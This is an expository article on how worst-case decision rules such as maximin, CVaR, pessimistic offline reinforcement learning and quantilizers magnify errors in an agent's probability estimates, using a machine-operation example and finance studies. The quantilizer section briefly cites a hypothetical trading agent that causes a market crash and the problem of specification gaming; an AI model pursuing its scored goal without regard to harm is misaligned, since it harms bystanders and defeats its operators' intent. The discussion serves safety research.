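# How worst-case decision rules amplify errors in an agent's probability estimates

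## The rules and what they take from a probability estimate

A worst-case decision rule chooses an action by how badly it could turn out, whereas the standard procedure weighs all of an action's outcomes by their probability. Statisticians devised the first worst-case rules in the mid-twentieth century for problems in which nobody could supply trustworthy probabilities. Economists later built a theory of choice on them, and computer scientists now use related rules in software agents, which are programs that select actions on their own. These rules are appealing because relying less on probabilities should reduce the harm when the probabilities are wrong. Whether it does depends on what the rule uses in their place, because each of these rules still takes some estimated quantity as an input.

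Suppose an agent has to decide every morning how hard to run a machine. The machine will turn out to be in one of three states, and the agent has an estimated probability for each.

| Action | Normal (0.90) | Strained (0.09) | Failure (0.01) | Expected utility | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 30 | −500 | 87.7 | −500 | 540 |
| Hedged | 80 | 60 | −100 | 76.4 | −100 | 140 |
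| Safe | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Expected utility is the average payoff of an action, weighted by the estimated probabilities of the states. For Bold it is 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × (−500) = 87.7, which is 11.3 points more than Hedged and exceeds Safe by far more. The possibility of failure takes only 5 points off Bold's total. If the true probability of failure were 0.05, with the extra 0.04 coming out of the normal state, Bold would be worth 63.7 and Hedged 69.2. The agent would then be running the machine too hard every day because it had underestimated the probability of a rare event.

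### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin ignores the probabilities and picks the action whose worst listed outcome is best. Here that is Safe, and it would still be Safe if failure had a probability of one in a billion. But maximin does depend on the list of states. Without failure on the list, the worst payoffs become 30, 60 and 40, so the rule picks Hedged. Whoever wrote the list had to judge which states were likely enough to include, and that judgement is a crude probability estimate.

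The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who framed it equivalently as minimising the maximum risk (expected loss). A biographical account hosted by the University of St Andrews dates it to 1939, in one of Wald's first papers in mathematical statistics. A decade later Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved under weak conditions that minimax solutions exist, using results about zero-sum two-person games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald made only a modest case for using the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote his 1950 book, where he wrote that minimax seems reasonable when a prior distribution (the probabilities held before the data come in) "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, recalls that Wald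 always put the rule forward without justifying it, remarking only that it might appeal to some.

Reviewing the 1950 book, Robbins (1951), in *Book Reviews*, pointed out that the analogy with games is strained because Nature, unlike an opponent, does not want the statistician to lose. Robbins then gave an example in which N independent trials each fail with the same unknown probability θ. The usual estimate of θ, the observed share of failures, has an average squared error of θ(1 − θ)/N. The minimax estimate has an average squared error of 1/[4(1 + √N)²] whatever θ is. With 100 trials that is about 0.0021, slightly better than the usual estimate when θ is one half (0.0025) and about twenty times worse when θ is 0.01 (0.0001). The minimax estimate keeps its average error constant by pulling every estimate towards one half, so a single failure in 100 trials yields an estimate of 0.055 rather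 than 0.01. If 0.055 is put into the payoff table, with the difference again taken from the normal state, the error introduced by the minimax estimate switches the choice from Bold (expected utility 61.0) to Hedged (68.4).

Savage's variant replaces payoffs with regrets. The regret of an action in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. (Savage called it loss because he found "regret" too charged with emotion.) If the machine fails, the best available payoff is 40, so Bold's regret is 540. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which in the table is again Safe, with 60. Savage also let the agent randomise. Choosing Hedged one time in three and Safe otherwise reduces the largest expected regret to about 46.7. Minimax regret depends on the list of states and the best payoff in each. Without the failure state, the largest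 regrets are 30 for Bold, 20 for Hedged and 60 for Safe, so minimax regret, like maximin, switches to Hedged.

Savage thought that maximin on raw payoffs was untenable, and illustrated why with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it brings 1 unit if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. Under maximin, the agent replaces the ladder however many tests suggest that it is sound, because any plan that ever uses the ladder has a worst case below −1. Under minimax regret, the agent can respond to tests. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Following the test carries an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.10 if it is sound, whereas always replacing the ladder carries a regret of 2 when it is sound. The agent therefore follows the test. I think this is an important advantage,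 because an agent whose rule can never respond to evidence has no use for better probability estimates.

Savage defended the regret rule by appealing to the vagueness of personal probabilities. Suppose a friend recommends some other action on good authority. Savage replies that the minimax action has a known ceiling on its regret, while the friend's action may have a ceiling many times higher. When told that his own probabilities favour the friend's action, he answers that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many personal probabilities, and that he may not know his own mind well enough to act on them. The table closely matches this situation. On the stated probabilities, Bold has an expected regret of 8.1, far below the 60 that Safe guarantees, but the 8.1 is only as reliable as the probability estimate of 0.01.

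The argument holds only if the guaranteed ceiling is small enough not to matter much. Savage also gave a counterexample, an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. An agent following the minimax regret rule would flip a coin to choose a side, though almost anyone in 1954 would have bet against obsolescence. In the 1971 preface, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

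### Rules that keep part of the estimate

Most later rules fall between using a single probability distribution and using no probabilities. Maxmin expected utility uses a probability set, the collection of distributions that an agent treats as possible. It picks the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when the set has one member, and the same as maximin when the set contains every distribution over the listed states.

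Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule with a thought experiment from Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns hold 100 balls each, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within each urn but prefer betting on urn A. No single probability fits this pattern, since black and red in urn B would both need a probability below one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that people have too little information about urn B to form one prior, so they consider several and value each bet at its minimum expected value across them. If the priors range from no black balls to all black balls, either bet on urn B has a minimum expected value of $0, compared with $50 for urn A.

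A theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy five conditions chooses as if by this rule, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. The distinctive conditions are uncertainty aversion (a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either) and certainty independence (mixing each of two bets with the same sure payoff does not change their ranking). The set in the theorem describes the chooser's preferences, and the proof does not show that it contains the true distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which the set holds the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. On that reading, their result bears on Wald's criterion, and someone has to estimate the set.

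In the machine example, if the probability of failure can lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05, with the normal state absorbing the difference, the least favourable value is 0.05 and the rule picks Hedged. If the upper end is 0.03, it picks Bold, 75.7 against 72.8. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper, compares the rule with a stricter standard, under which one action beats another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. The paper calls the stricter standard objective and the minimum subjective. With failure between 0.01 and 0.05, Bold and Hedged are both better than Safe under every distribution, but which of the two is better depends on the distribution. Taking the minimum therefore decides between Bold and Hedged when the estimates do not. Maximin picks Safe, even though it is the worst action under every distribution in the set.

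Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies a similar idea to training and planning. It guards against the worst distribution within a set centred on the estimated one, and the designer chooses the set's radius.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst share α of cases. For α = 0.10 in the table, the worst tenth consists of all the failure and strained cases, and CVaR is −23 for Bold, 44 for Hedged and 40 for Safe. For α = 0.05 it is −76, 28 and 40, so the choice moves from Hedged to Safe. CVaR depends on the tail of the estimated distribution, where there are usually the fewest records. It also divides by α, so its amplification factor is large when α is small. This factor is the most by which a rule can multiply a small probability error when it values an action, compared with expected utility.

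### Learners and quantilizers

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions work best. In the offline version, it learns only from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and cannot try actions itself. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning lowers the estimated value of actions with little data. It subtracts from each value estimate a penalty based on the estimated uncertainty, which is the key input here.

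The penalty guards against a selection effect. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that a poorly covered action can look excellent by chance and mislead a learner that picks the highest estimate, an effect they call spurious correlation. If the machine's log contains 16 days of Bold and 2,500 days of Hedged, there is an 85 per cent chance that none of the 16 Bold days was a failure. With 15 normal days and one strained day, Bold's average is 95.6, well above its expected utility of 87.7. A penalty of 100 divided by the square root of the number of days takes 25 points off Bold and 2 off Hedged. If Hedged's average is close to 76.4, Hedged comes out ahead, at about 74 to Bold's 71.

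Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism removes the spurious correlation from the learner's shortfall if the penalty is a valid uncertainty quantifier, roughly a bound that covers the estimation error with high probability. This condition is hard to check in large neural networks. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that both value and uncertainty estimates are inaccurate early in training. Other methods have no explicit error bar. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the popular algorithm CQL has an implicit one, which grows with the ratio of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the policy that generated the data took it.

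Quantilizers address a different worry, that the payoffs leave out something the operators care about. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer draws an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of trusted behaviour, such as what a human operator would be likely to do. The scores are meant to push it towards good outcomes while the base distribution keeps it away from bizarre ones.

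Suppose trusted operators choose Bold 10 per cent of the time, Hedged 60 per cent and Safe 30 per cent. With q = 0.5, the best-scoring half contains all of the Bold choices and two thirds of the Hedged ones, so the quantilizer plays Bold 20 per cent of the time and Hedged 80 per cent. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which also limits the expected cost. The state probabilities affect the result only through the ranking of the actions, but errors in the base distribution affect it directly. If the operators' true rate of choosing Bold is 10 per cent but the estimate is 20, with Hedged at 50, the quantilizer plays Bold 40 per cent of the time instead of 20. Some error of this kind is normal, since the quantilizer may have only samples from the base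 distribution, as Carey notes it did in his own experiments.

| Rule | Estimated input | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Probability of every state | Bold |
| Maximin | List of states | Safe |
| Minimax regret | List of states and best payoff in each | Safe |
| Maxmin expected utility | Probability set | Hedged, for failure between 0.01 and 0.05 |
| CVaR | Tail of the distribution | Hedged at α = 0.10, Safe at α = 0.05 |
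| Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning | Error bar on each value | Hedged, for the log above |
| Quantilizer | Base distribution | Hedged four times in five, otherwise Bold |

### Calibration and three kinds of error

The usual standard for a probability estimate is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who says 0.01 is calibrated at that value if the machine fails on about one in a hundred of the days given that forecast. Because calibration is a property of many forecasts together, it can hide errors on particular days. Suppose one day in five is dangerous, with a failure probability of 0.05, and the machine never fails on the other days. A forecaster who says 0.01 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but an agent that maximises expected utility on those forecasts will run the machine at Bold on the dangerous days, when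 Hedged is better. Decision calibration is a separate test that compares forecasts with outcomes among the cases that lead to each action.

Some errors in a probability estimate are random noise from limited data, and more data shrinks them. If the true failure rate is 0.01 per day, 100 days of data have a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures and a 26 per cent chance of containing two or more, which would make the estimate at least double the true rate. This noise can affect even maximin, which doesn't use probabilities directly. An analyst who lists only the states in the record would leave out failure 37 per cent of the time, and maximin would then pick Hedged instead of Safe.

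Systematic bias pushes the estimate in the same direction however much data the agent collects. Suppose the machine's logger often fails along with the machine, so that half of all machine failures go unrecorded. After 10,000 days the estimated failure rate will be close to 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.0007, so the true rate of 0.01 will be about seven standard errors away. A probability set or penalty sized by that standard error will shrink as data accumulates, even though the estimate stays wrong. The guarantee that Jin and colleagues prove does not cover this case, because it assumes that the rewards and transitions in the dataset come from the environment in which the agent will act.

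Deliberate perturbation is an error that someone chooses with the decision in mind. Under the same assumption in Jin and colleagues' proof, an adversary can choose which actions enter the log but cannot falsify what happened after them. Savage discussed a version of minimax regret for groups, in which each member calculates the regret of every action from their own probabilities and the group picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. He warned that members might lie about their probabilities to sway the result. If one member puts the chance of failure at 0.01 and another at 0.05, Bold's largest regret is 5.5 points, for the second member, and Hedged's is 11.3, for the first, so the group picks Bold from the three unmixed actions. If the second member claims 0.10 instead, Bold's largest regret appears to rise to 26.5, and the group switches to Hedged.

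## Calculating how much a rule magnifies an error

An auditor can calculate how much a rule magnifies probability errors without knowing whether they come from noise, bias or tampering. The auditor first writes the rule's value for an action as a weighted sum of the action's payoffs, then divides the largest weight each state can receive by that state's estimated probability. The largest of these ratios is the amplification factor. An error can change the action's value by at most this factor times the size of the probability error times the spread of the action's payoffs. The auditor then finds the switching point, which is the estimated probability at which the rule's choice changes, and checks whether a plausible error could push the estimate past it.

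### How far an action's value can move

Let d be the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the estimated probability of failure is 0.01 but the true probability is 0.015, and the extra 0.005 comes from the strained state, d is 0.005. Let R be the difference between an action's best and worst payoffs, which is 600 for Bold, 180 for Hedged and zero for Safe.

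An error of size d moves a total probability of d from some states to others. The most harmful error moves all of it from the state with the best payoff to the state with the worst, so expected utility changes by at most d times the payoff range, or dR. For Bold, the maximum change is 0.005 × 600 = 3 points. The actual change is 2.65 points because the probability came from the strained state, where Bold earns 30 rather than 100.

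A large enough R makes even this ceiling useless. If a failure under Bold lost 50,000 points instead of 500, an error of 0.001 would change Bold's expected utility by about 50. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) traces this problem to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, who pointed out in 2000 that a plan optimised for estimated inputs can perform far worse than expected when the estimates are very nearly right. Expected utility, with a factor of 1, is the baseline for the comparison, but it is not immune to small errors.

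Under CVaR, a state that lies wholly within the worst share α of cases gets a weight of its probability divided by α. With α = 0.05 the factor is 20. The proof uses a formula that Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, a study of stock ordering, take from earlier work by Rockafellar and Uryasev. For payoffs instead of losses, the formula is

CVaR = the maximum over t of { t − E[(t − X)⁺] / α },

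where X is the payoff, t is a threshold, and (t − X)⁺ is the amount by which the payoff falls short of the threshold, or zero if it does not. The maximising threshold lies within the payoff range, so the deficit is always between 0 and R, and its expectation moves by at most dR for the reason given above. Dividing by α gives a ceiling of dR/α. CVaR can never move by more than R, so the ceiling is informative only when d is smaller than α.

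The machine example shows where the factor comes from. The probability of the normal state is fixed at 0.90 and the probability of failure is p, which leaves 0.10 − p for the strained state. At p = 0, the worst 5% of cases for Bold are all strained days, and its CVaR is 30. At p = 0.05, they are all failures, and its CVaR is −500. That rise in p lowers Bold's CVaR by 530 points but its expected utility by only 26.5. Raising p further doesn't change the CVaR. Under maximin, the full 530-point drop happens as soon as p rises above 0, because failure is then possible.

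For pure maximin, the factor is zero as long as the list of states stays the same. But if the analyst lists every state with a positive estimated probability, raising one state's estimate from zero to one in a billion changes Bold's value by 530 points. Any smaller positive estimate would change it by the same amount, so the factor has no finite upper limit.

A rule can also mix the two approaches by giving weight 1 − ε to expected utility and weight ε to the worst listed payoff. An error in the probabilities affects only the expected utility part, so it changes the value by at most (1 − ε)dR, and the rule damps errors. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 0.9. An auditor who instead divided the failure state's total weight by its probability would greatly overstate the factor. At p = 0.01, that weight is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, almost eleven times the probability, but 0.1 of it is constant and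 doesn't change when the probability does.

Both CVaR and the mixed rule are forms of maxmin expected utility, and their probability sets explain why they differ in how much they magnify an error. If an error shifts every distribution in a set by at most d, the lowest expected utility in the set moves by at most dR, so taking a minimum does not by itself magnify the error. The mixed rule's set contains every distribution that keeps a share 1 − ε of the estimate and places the rest anywhere on the list. CVaR's set contains distributions that multiply the estimated probabilities by up to 1/α, which also multiplies their errors, much as a quantilizer can multiply an error in its base distribution by up to 1/q.

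| Rule | Ceiling for an error d | Change in Bold when p goes from 0.010 to 0.015 | Choice at p = 0.010 | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | dR | −2.65 | Bold | p ≈ 0.041 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | dR/α | −53 | Safe | p = 0.00625 |
| Mixed rule, ε = 0.1 | (1 − ε)dR | −2.4 | Hedged | None from 0 to 0.10 |
| Maximin | 0, or up to R if the list changes | 0 | Safe | Only if failure leaves the list |

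### Where the choice changes

The switching points in the table come from setting the values of two actions equal. The expected utility of Bold is 93 − 530p and that of Hedged is 78 − 160p, so they are equal when p is 15/370, or about 4.1 per cent. Bold is the wrong choice only if the true probability of failure is at least four times the estimate.

At α = 0.05, Hedged has a CVaR of 60 − 3,200p when p is at most 0.05, and Safe has a CVaR of 40. The two are equal at p = 0.625 per cent. Bold is never the best choice, because its CVaR is 30 even when failure is impossible. The estimate of 1 per cent is 0.375 percentage points from this switching point, but about 3 points from the switching point under expected utility.

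Ordinary sampling noise can shift the estimate enough to change CVaR's choice. If the true rate is 0.01, 37 per cent of 100-day logs contain no failures, and CVaR picks Hedged for all of these. Expected utility switches only if there are five or more failures, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time. Even with 1,000 days, there is a 13 per cent chance of six or fewer failures, few enough to switch CVaR's choice. The faulty logger that misses half of all failures switches it permanently. At the resulting estimate of 0.005, Hedged appears to have a CVaR of 44, but its true CVaR is 28.

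The mistaken choice is still fairly cautious. Hedged loses 100 in a failure and Bold loses 500, so an agent that uses CVaR with the faulty log loses less in a failure than an agent that maximises expected utility with perfect data. But the error removes the protection that the operator thought the rule provided.

With ε = 0.1, the mixed rule values Bold at 33.7 − 477p, Hedged at 60.2 − 144p and Safe at 40. Hedged ranks first for every p from 0 to 0.10, so errors in p within that range don't change the choice. Most of this stability comes from the constant term, which takes 50 points off Bold and only 10 off Hedged, leaving Hedged well ahead of both alternatives. The damping contributes little because it is only 10 per cent. The rule is still vulnerable to a mistake in the list. If the list omits failure, the constant term changes and Bold wins by 86.7 to 76.2.

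A rule with a low amplification factor can still have a switching point close to the estimate. With ε = 0.03 the mixed rule still damps errors slightly, but it switches between Bold and Hedged at p = 0.71 per cent, which is closer to the estimate than CVaR's switching point. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers CVaR's factor from 20 to 10, but it also moves the switching point to 1.25 per cent, only 0.25 percentage points from the estimate. Anyone who changes α or ε has to recalculate the switching point.

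Operations researchers studied switching points for expected utility long before the current rules existed. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, Isaacs (1963) derived an analytical measure of how sensitive a choice is to subjective probability estimates and suggested a way to resolve conflicts when the sensitivity is high. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) re-examined that paper and outlined six ways to help someone who is not satisfied with their probabilities. Of these, they examined in detail how to find the smallest change to the estimates that would make a different action best, and gave an iterative algorithm for it.

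If distance is measured by total variation, finding the smallest perturbation that erases one action's lead over another needs no algorithm. Bold beats Hedged by 20 points in the normal state and loses to it by 30 in the strained state and 400 in failure. On the estimated probabilities, Bold leads by 11.3 points overall. The smallest change that erases this lead moves probability from the normal state, where Bold does best against Hedged, to failure, where it does worst. Each unit of probability moved reduces the lead by 420 points, so the minimum perturbation is 11.3/420, or 0.027, which puts the switching point at p = 3.7 per cent. The earlier figure of 4.1 per cent is higher because it was calculated by moving probability only between the strained and failure states. An auditor who varies one probability has to decide which other probability changes to compensate, and the most cautious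 choice is the one that reduces the lead fastest.

At the switching point the two actions are equally good, so choosing either one loses nothing. A 1969 follow-up, *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, therefore looked for the nearest distribution at which a better decision would improve the result by some fixed amount. For an improvement of 10 points over Bold, the calculation above gives a distance of (11.3 + 10)/420 = 0.051, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 6.1 per cent. If the operator can tolerate losses under 10 points, this is the relevant distance.

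*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) also gives a general upper bound on the loss in expected value. If no action's estimated value is wrong by more than e, the chosen action is at most 2e worse than the best one, plus any loss from an incomplete search. The factor is 2 because the estimate can be too high by e for the chosen action and too low by e for the best one. For the machine with d = 0.005, e is at most 3 under expected utility and 60 under CVaR, so the bounds are 6 and 120 points, each on the rule's own scale. The faulty logger loses 12 points of CVaR, far below the bound. According to the same paper, e must also cover untried options, and a low average error on validation data does not establish that it does.

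### Noise in the payoffs

So far the payoffs in the table have been exact. If the agent has to estimate them too, a worst-case rule introduces a bias that doesn't depend on the probability estimates. Suppose an agent simulates an action in ten scenarios, the true payoff is 50 in every one, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is unbiased, but maximin uses only the lowest of the ten, which is usually one that the noise has pushed down. On average it is 1.54 standard deviations too low, so the action appears to guarantee 34.6. With a hundred scenarios, the bias is 2.51 standard deviations and the apparent guarantee is 24.9.

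The noisy action is better in every scenario than an action with a certain payoff of 40, yet with four or more scenarios its average estimated minimum falls below 40. Adding scenarios to be thorough therefore makes any noisy action look worse. The effect is stronger when the computing budget is fixed, because each scenario then gets fewer simulations. If a single simulation has a standard deviation of 100 and 1,000 simulations are split evenly, the bias is about 15 points with ten scenarios and about 79 with a hundred, where each scenario gets only ten runs.

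A similar bias, in the opposite direction, affects expected utility. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described an "optimizer's curse", in which someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The estimate for the chosen option is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. That true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So the estimate for the chosen option is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

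With independent normal noise, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. Both biases shrink when the true values are further apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a table in that article that came from a faulty simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. At a separation of two standard deviations, it is 0.21, not 0.05. In the machine example, Bold's payoff in a failure is 530 points below its next worst payoff, so noise of 10 points would cause almost no bias in its minimum.

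Smith and Winkler also noted that picking the plan with the highest estimated value adds less bias when the error is in an input the plans share. Several plans for a research project, for instance, may all depend on one estimated probability of technical success, and if that estimate is too high, all the plans look too good. The failure probability in the machine example is also a shared input. Underestimating it makes both Bold and Hedged look too good, but it inflates Bold's estimated value more than three times as much.

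Maximin combines the two biases because it picks the highest of several minimums, but they do not cancel. With three equally good actions and ten equally good scenarios each, the winning action's apparent guarantee is about one standard deviation too low. Rules that are only mildly pessimistic can instead overestimate the chosen action's value. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the results of DRO models are typically still worse on average than estimated, although these models do better than those that take the estimated distribution as correct. Pessimism lowers every estimate, but picking the highest one introduces an upward bias, which can be the larger effect when the radius is small.

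Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst combines each noisy estimate with a prior distribution for the true values and picks the option with the highest posterior mean. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a similar hierarchical Bayesian analysis that its author co-published a year after Smith and Winkler's. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. An analyst could apply the same correction to scenario payoffs before a maximin rule takes their minimum, but it would face the same objection.

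### Evidence from finance

Banks have used tail-risk measures for decades, and finance researchers have quantified how errors affect them. These researchers usually call CVaR expected shortfall and compare it with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability α. VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond that point.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, started from 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, supplied by the bank Société Générale. With α = 0.01, VaR was $8.887 million and expected shortfall $9.291 million. They then added one more observation and varied its size. VaR hardly reacted, whereas an extra loss of $20 million raised expected shortfall by about 12 per cent. They proved that the sensitivity of expected shortfall to a new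 loss grows in a straight line with slope 1/α and has no upper limit, while the sensitivity of VaR is bounded. The slope is the amplification factor again, but with no fixed payoff range to cap the damage. (DRO can have similar trouble with outliers.)

Fitting a distribution to the data does not necessarily help. When Cont and colleagues estimated expected shortfall by fitting a normal distribution, the estimate's sensitivity to a new loss grew with the square of that loss. They also proposed a more robust measure, an average of VaR levels that leaves out the most extreme tail. But if the omitted part is smaller than one observation's share of the data, this measure gives the same number as expected shortfall. It is more robust only when it discards some of the worst losses on record, and an agent that must avoid disasters can hardly ignore those losses.

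Others have defended expected shortfall (CVaR) along these lines. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that it was meant to remedy VaR's insensitivity to large losses. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, found that in many simple problems where someone chooses a portfolio to minimise the measure, VaR generally leads to choices that are not robust and expected shortfall to choices that are. The machine example shows how this can happen. With α = 0.05, failure does not affect VaR while p is below 0.05, and the rule picks Hedged. Just above 0.05, the value of Hedged drops by 160 points at once and the choice switches to Safe. CVaR is continuous and declines steadily over the same range, but its slope is steep. The two findings can therefore both hold, and continuity helps little when an agent's errors are large compared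 with α.

*Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009 working paper; final version 2011) examines how a steep slope affects actual choices. The researchers built three artificial markets in five assets, based on 25 years of monthly returns for stock indices. Returns in one market were normally distributed. In the other two, there was a 5 per cent chance each month of a shock that hit every asset, with an exponential tail in one market and a fatter, power-law tail in the other. An investor who sees only a sample of months picks the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR. Because the researchers knew the true distribution, they could compare the investor's estimated CVaR with the true one, and with the result of minimising variance instead. The ranges below cover 50 simulations and are percentages of the sum invested, per month.

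| Market and sample | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR | True CVaR when minimising variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 50 months | 1.7–3.8 | 4.7–7.2 | 4.7–5.6 |
| Normal, 400 months | 3.8–5.0 | 4.6–5.6 | 4.6–4.7 |
| Exponential shocks, 50 months | 1.9–47.1 | 22.0–111.2 | 23.0–23.9 |
| Exponential shocks, 400 months | 12.4–34.4 | 21.9–28.8 | 23.4–23.8 |
| Power-law shocks, 50 months | 2.6–6.9 | 10.4–27.6 | 9.9–21.5 |
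| Power-law shocks, 400 months | 5.6–9.5 | 9.9–11.8 | 9.8–15.8 |

In the normal market with 50 months of data, the highest perceived risk was lower than the lowest true risk. Estimated CVaR was already slightly too low for randomly drawn portfolios, and optimisation widened the gap, as expected from the optimizer's curse. The worst 1 per cent of 50 months is half a month, so the investor was in effect applying maximin to the 50 months of data. With a 5 per cent monthly chance of a shock, about 8 per cent of 50-month samples contain no shock, which probably explains the lowest perceived risk in the exponential market.

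The last row of the table shows the best result for CVaR. With 400 months of data and power-law shocks, minimising CVaR avoided the bad outcomes that minimising variance sometimes produced. But Lim and colleagues point out that investors rarely use data more than five years old, because markets change. An agent with a long record from a stable environment would be in a better position than those investors.

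The amount of data an agent needs depends on how many options it has. Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005), in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, simulated portfolios of N assets with T observations of each, and found that for large portfolios the error depends on the ratio N/T. Minimising variance multiplies the true risk by 1/√(1 − N/T) on average, an excess of 22 per cent with three observations per asset. The error becomes infinite at one observation per asset for variance, at two for maximal loss (the portfolio version of maximin), and at more than two for expected shortfall. Maximal loss was the most sensitive of the four measures they tested because it uses only the worst cases in the data.

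*Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) calculates how much data is needed to limit this error. At α = 0.025, the level that bank regulators had proposed, keeping the error in expected shortfall to 10 per cent takes 35 observations per asset. Keeping it to 5 per cent takes 72, which for 100 stocks means almost 29 years of daily prices. At α = 0.10 the requirements are 17 and 33. Cutting α from 0.10 to 0.025 thus roughly doubles the data needed, while the ceiling dR/α quadruples. The ceiling is for an error concentrated where it does the most harm, such as a biased logger or an adversary might produce. Sampling noise is spread over the whole distribution and usually does less harm.

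These figures assume normal returns and unlimited short selling (bets against an asset), so the investor can take enormous positions on a chance pattern in the data. A ban on short selling prevents the infinite errors, though Kondor and colleagues expect the portfolio to keep jumping between extreme permitted positions as the sample changes. An agent that tunes hundreds of continuous settings against a tail measure could make the same kind of error, but one with three fixed actions cannot.

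Besbes and Rieger found a comparable slowdown in a much simpler problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. When the shop minimises expected cost, the worst-case shortfall from the ideal order shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past observations. Under CVaR the best possible rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The obvious method of choosing the order that would have been best on past data can fail to converge. These results apply when CVaR covers randomness in the sample as well as in future demand, as it might for a firm that uses the same method in many shops. In the example used to prove that the method can fail, it keeps jumping between two extreme orders, either of which would be ideal if CVaR covered only future demand. Averaging several neighbouring values from the sorted demand record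 steadies the order and achieves the best rate.

Steadying a choice can also make it less responsive to the data. Kondor, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall*, argue that a penalty strong enough to cure the instability of large portfolios would also suppress almost all the information in the data. The result would then reflect the penalty, they say, and the investor might as well ask an expert. The same can happen with the mixed rule. In the machine example, once ε exceeds about 0.21, the mixed rule picks Safe whatever the probability of failure, so better estimates can no longer improve the choice.

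## Testing and correcting the forecasts before adding caution

A cautious rule limits the harm from forecast errors but leaves the errors in place. An operator with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can measure the errors and may be able to correct them, which often has smaller downsides than adding caution. The measurement has to show how the errors affect the decision, because forecasts that look accurate on average can still lead to the wrong choice every time, and even daily errors may never change a choice.

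### Testing one action at a time

Suppose the machine's forecaster now gives a failure probability each morning, which is 0.01 on 40 per cent of days, 0.03 on another 40 per cent and 0.06 on the rest. The probability of the strained state stays at 0.09, and that of the normal state adjusts so that the three sum to 1. If the failure probability is p, the expected utility is 93.7 − 600p for Bold and 78.2 − 180p for Hedged, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks Bold whenever p is below about 0.037. It therefore chooses Bold when the forecast is 0.01 or 0.03, and Hedged when it is 0.06.

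Decision calibration requires that, among the days that lead to each action, the average forecast match the observed failure rate. On the Bold days the average forecast is 0.02, so 800 of them should include about 16 failures. If the forecaster learned from the faulty logger that misses half of all failures, the true number will be about 32, a rate of 0.04, which is above the switching point. The auditor has to count the failures from another source, such as repair invoices, because forecasts learned from the faulty log will match the failure rate in that log.

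Doubling every forecast raises the average payoff on the 800 days from 69.7 to 74.6. Days with a corrected forecast of 0.02 stay at Bold, and days with 0.06 move to Hedged. A cautious operator might instead run the machine at Hedged on all 800 days, but that raises the average payoff only to 71.0.

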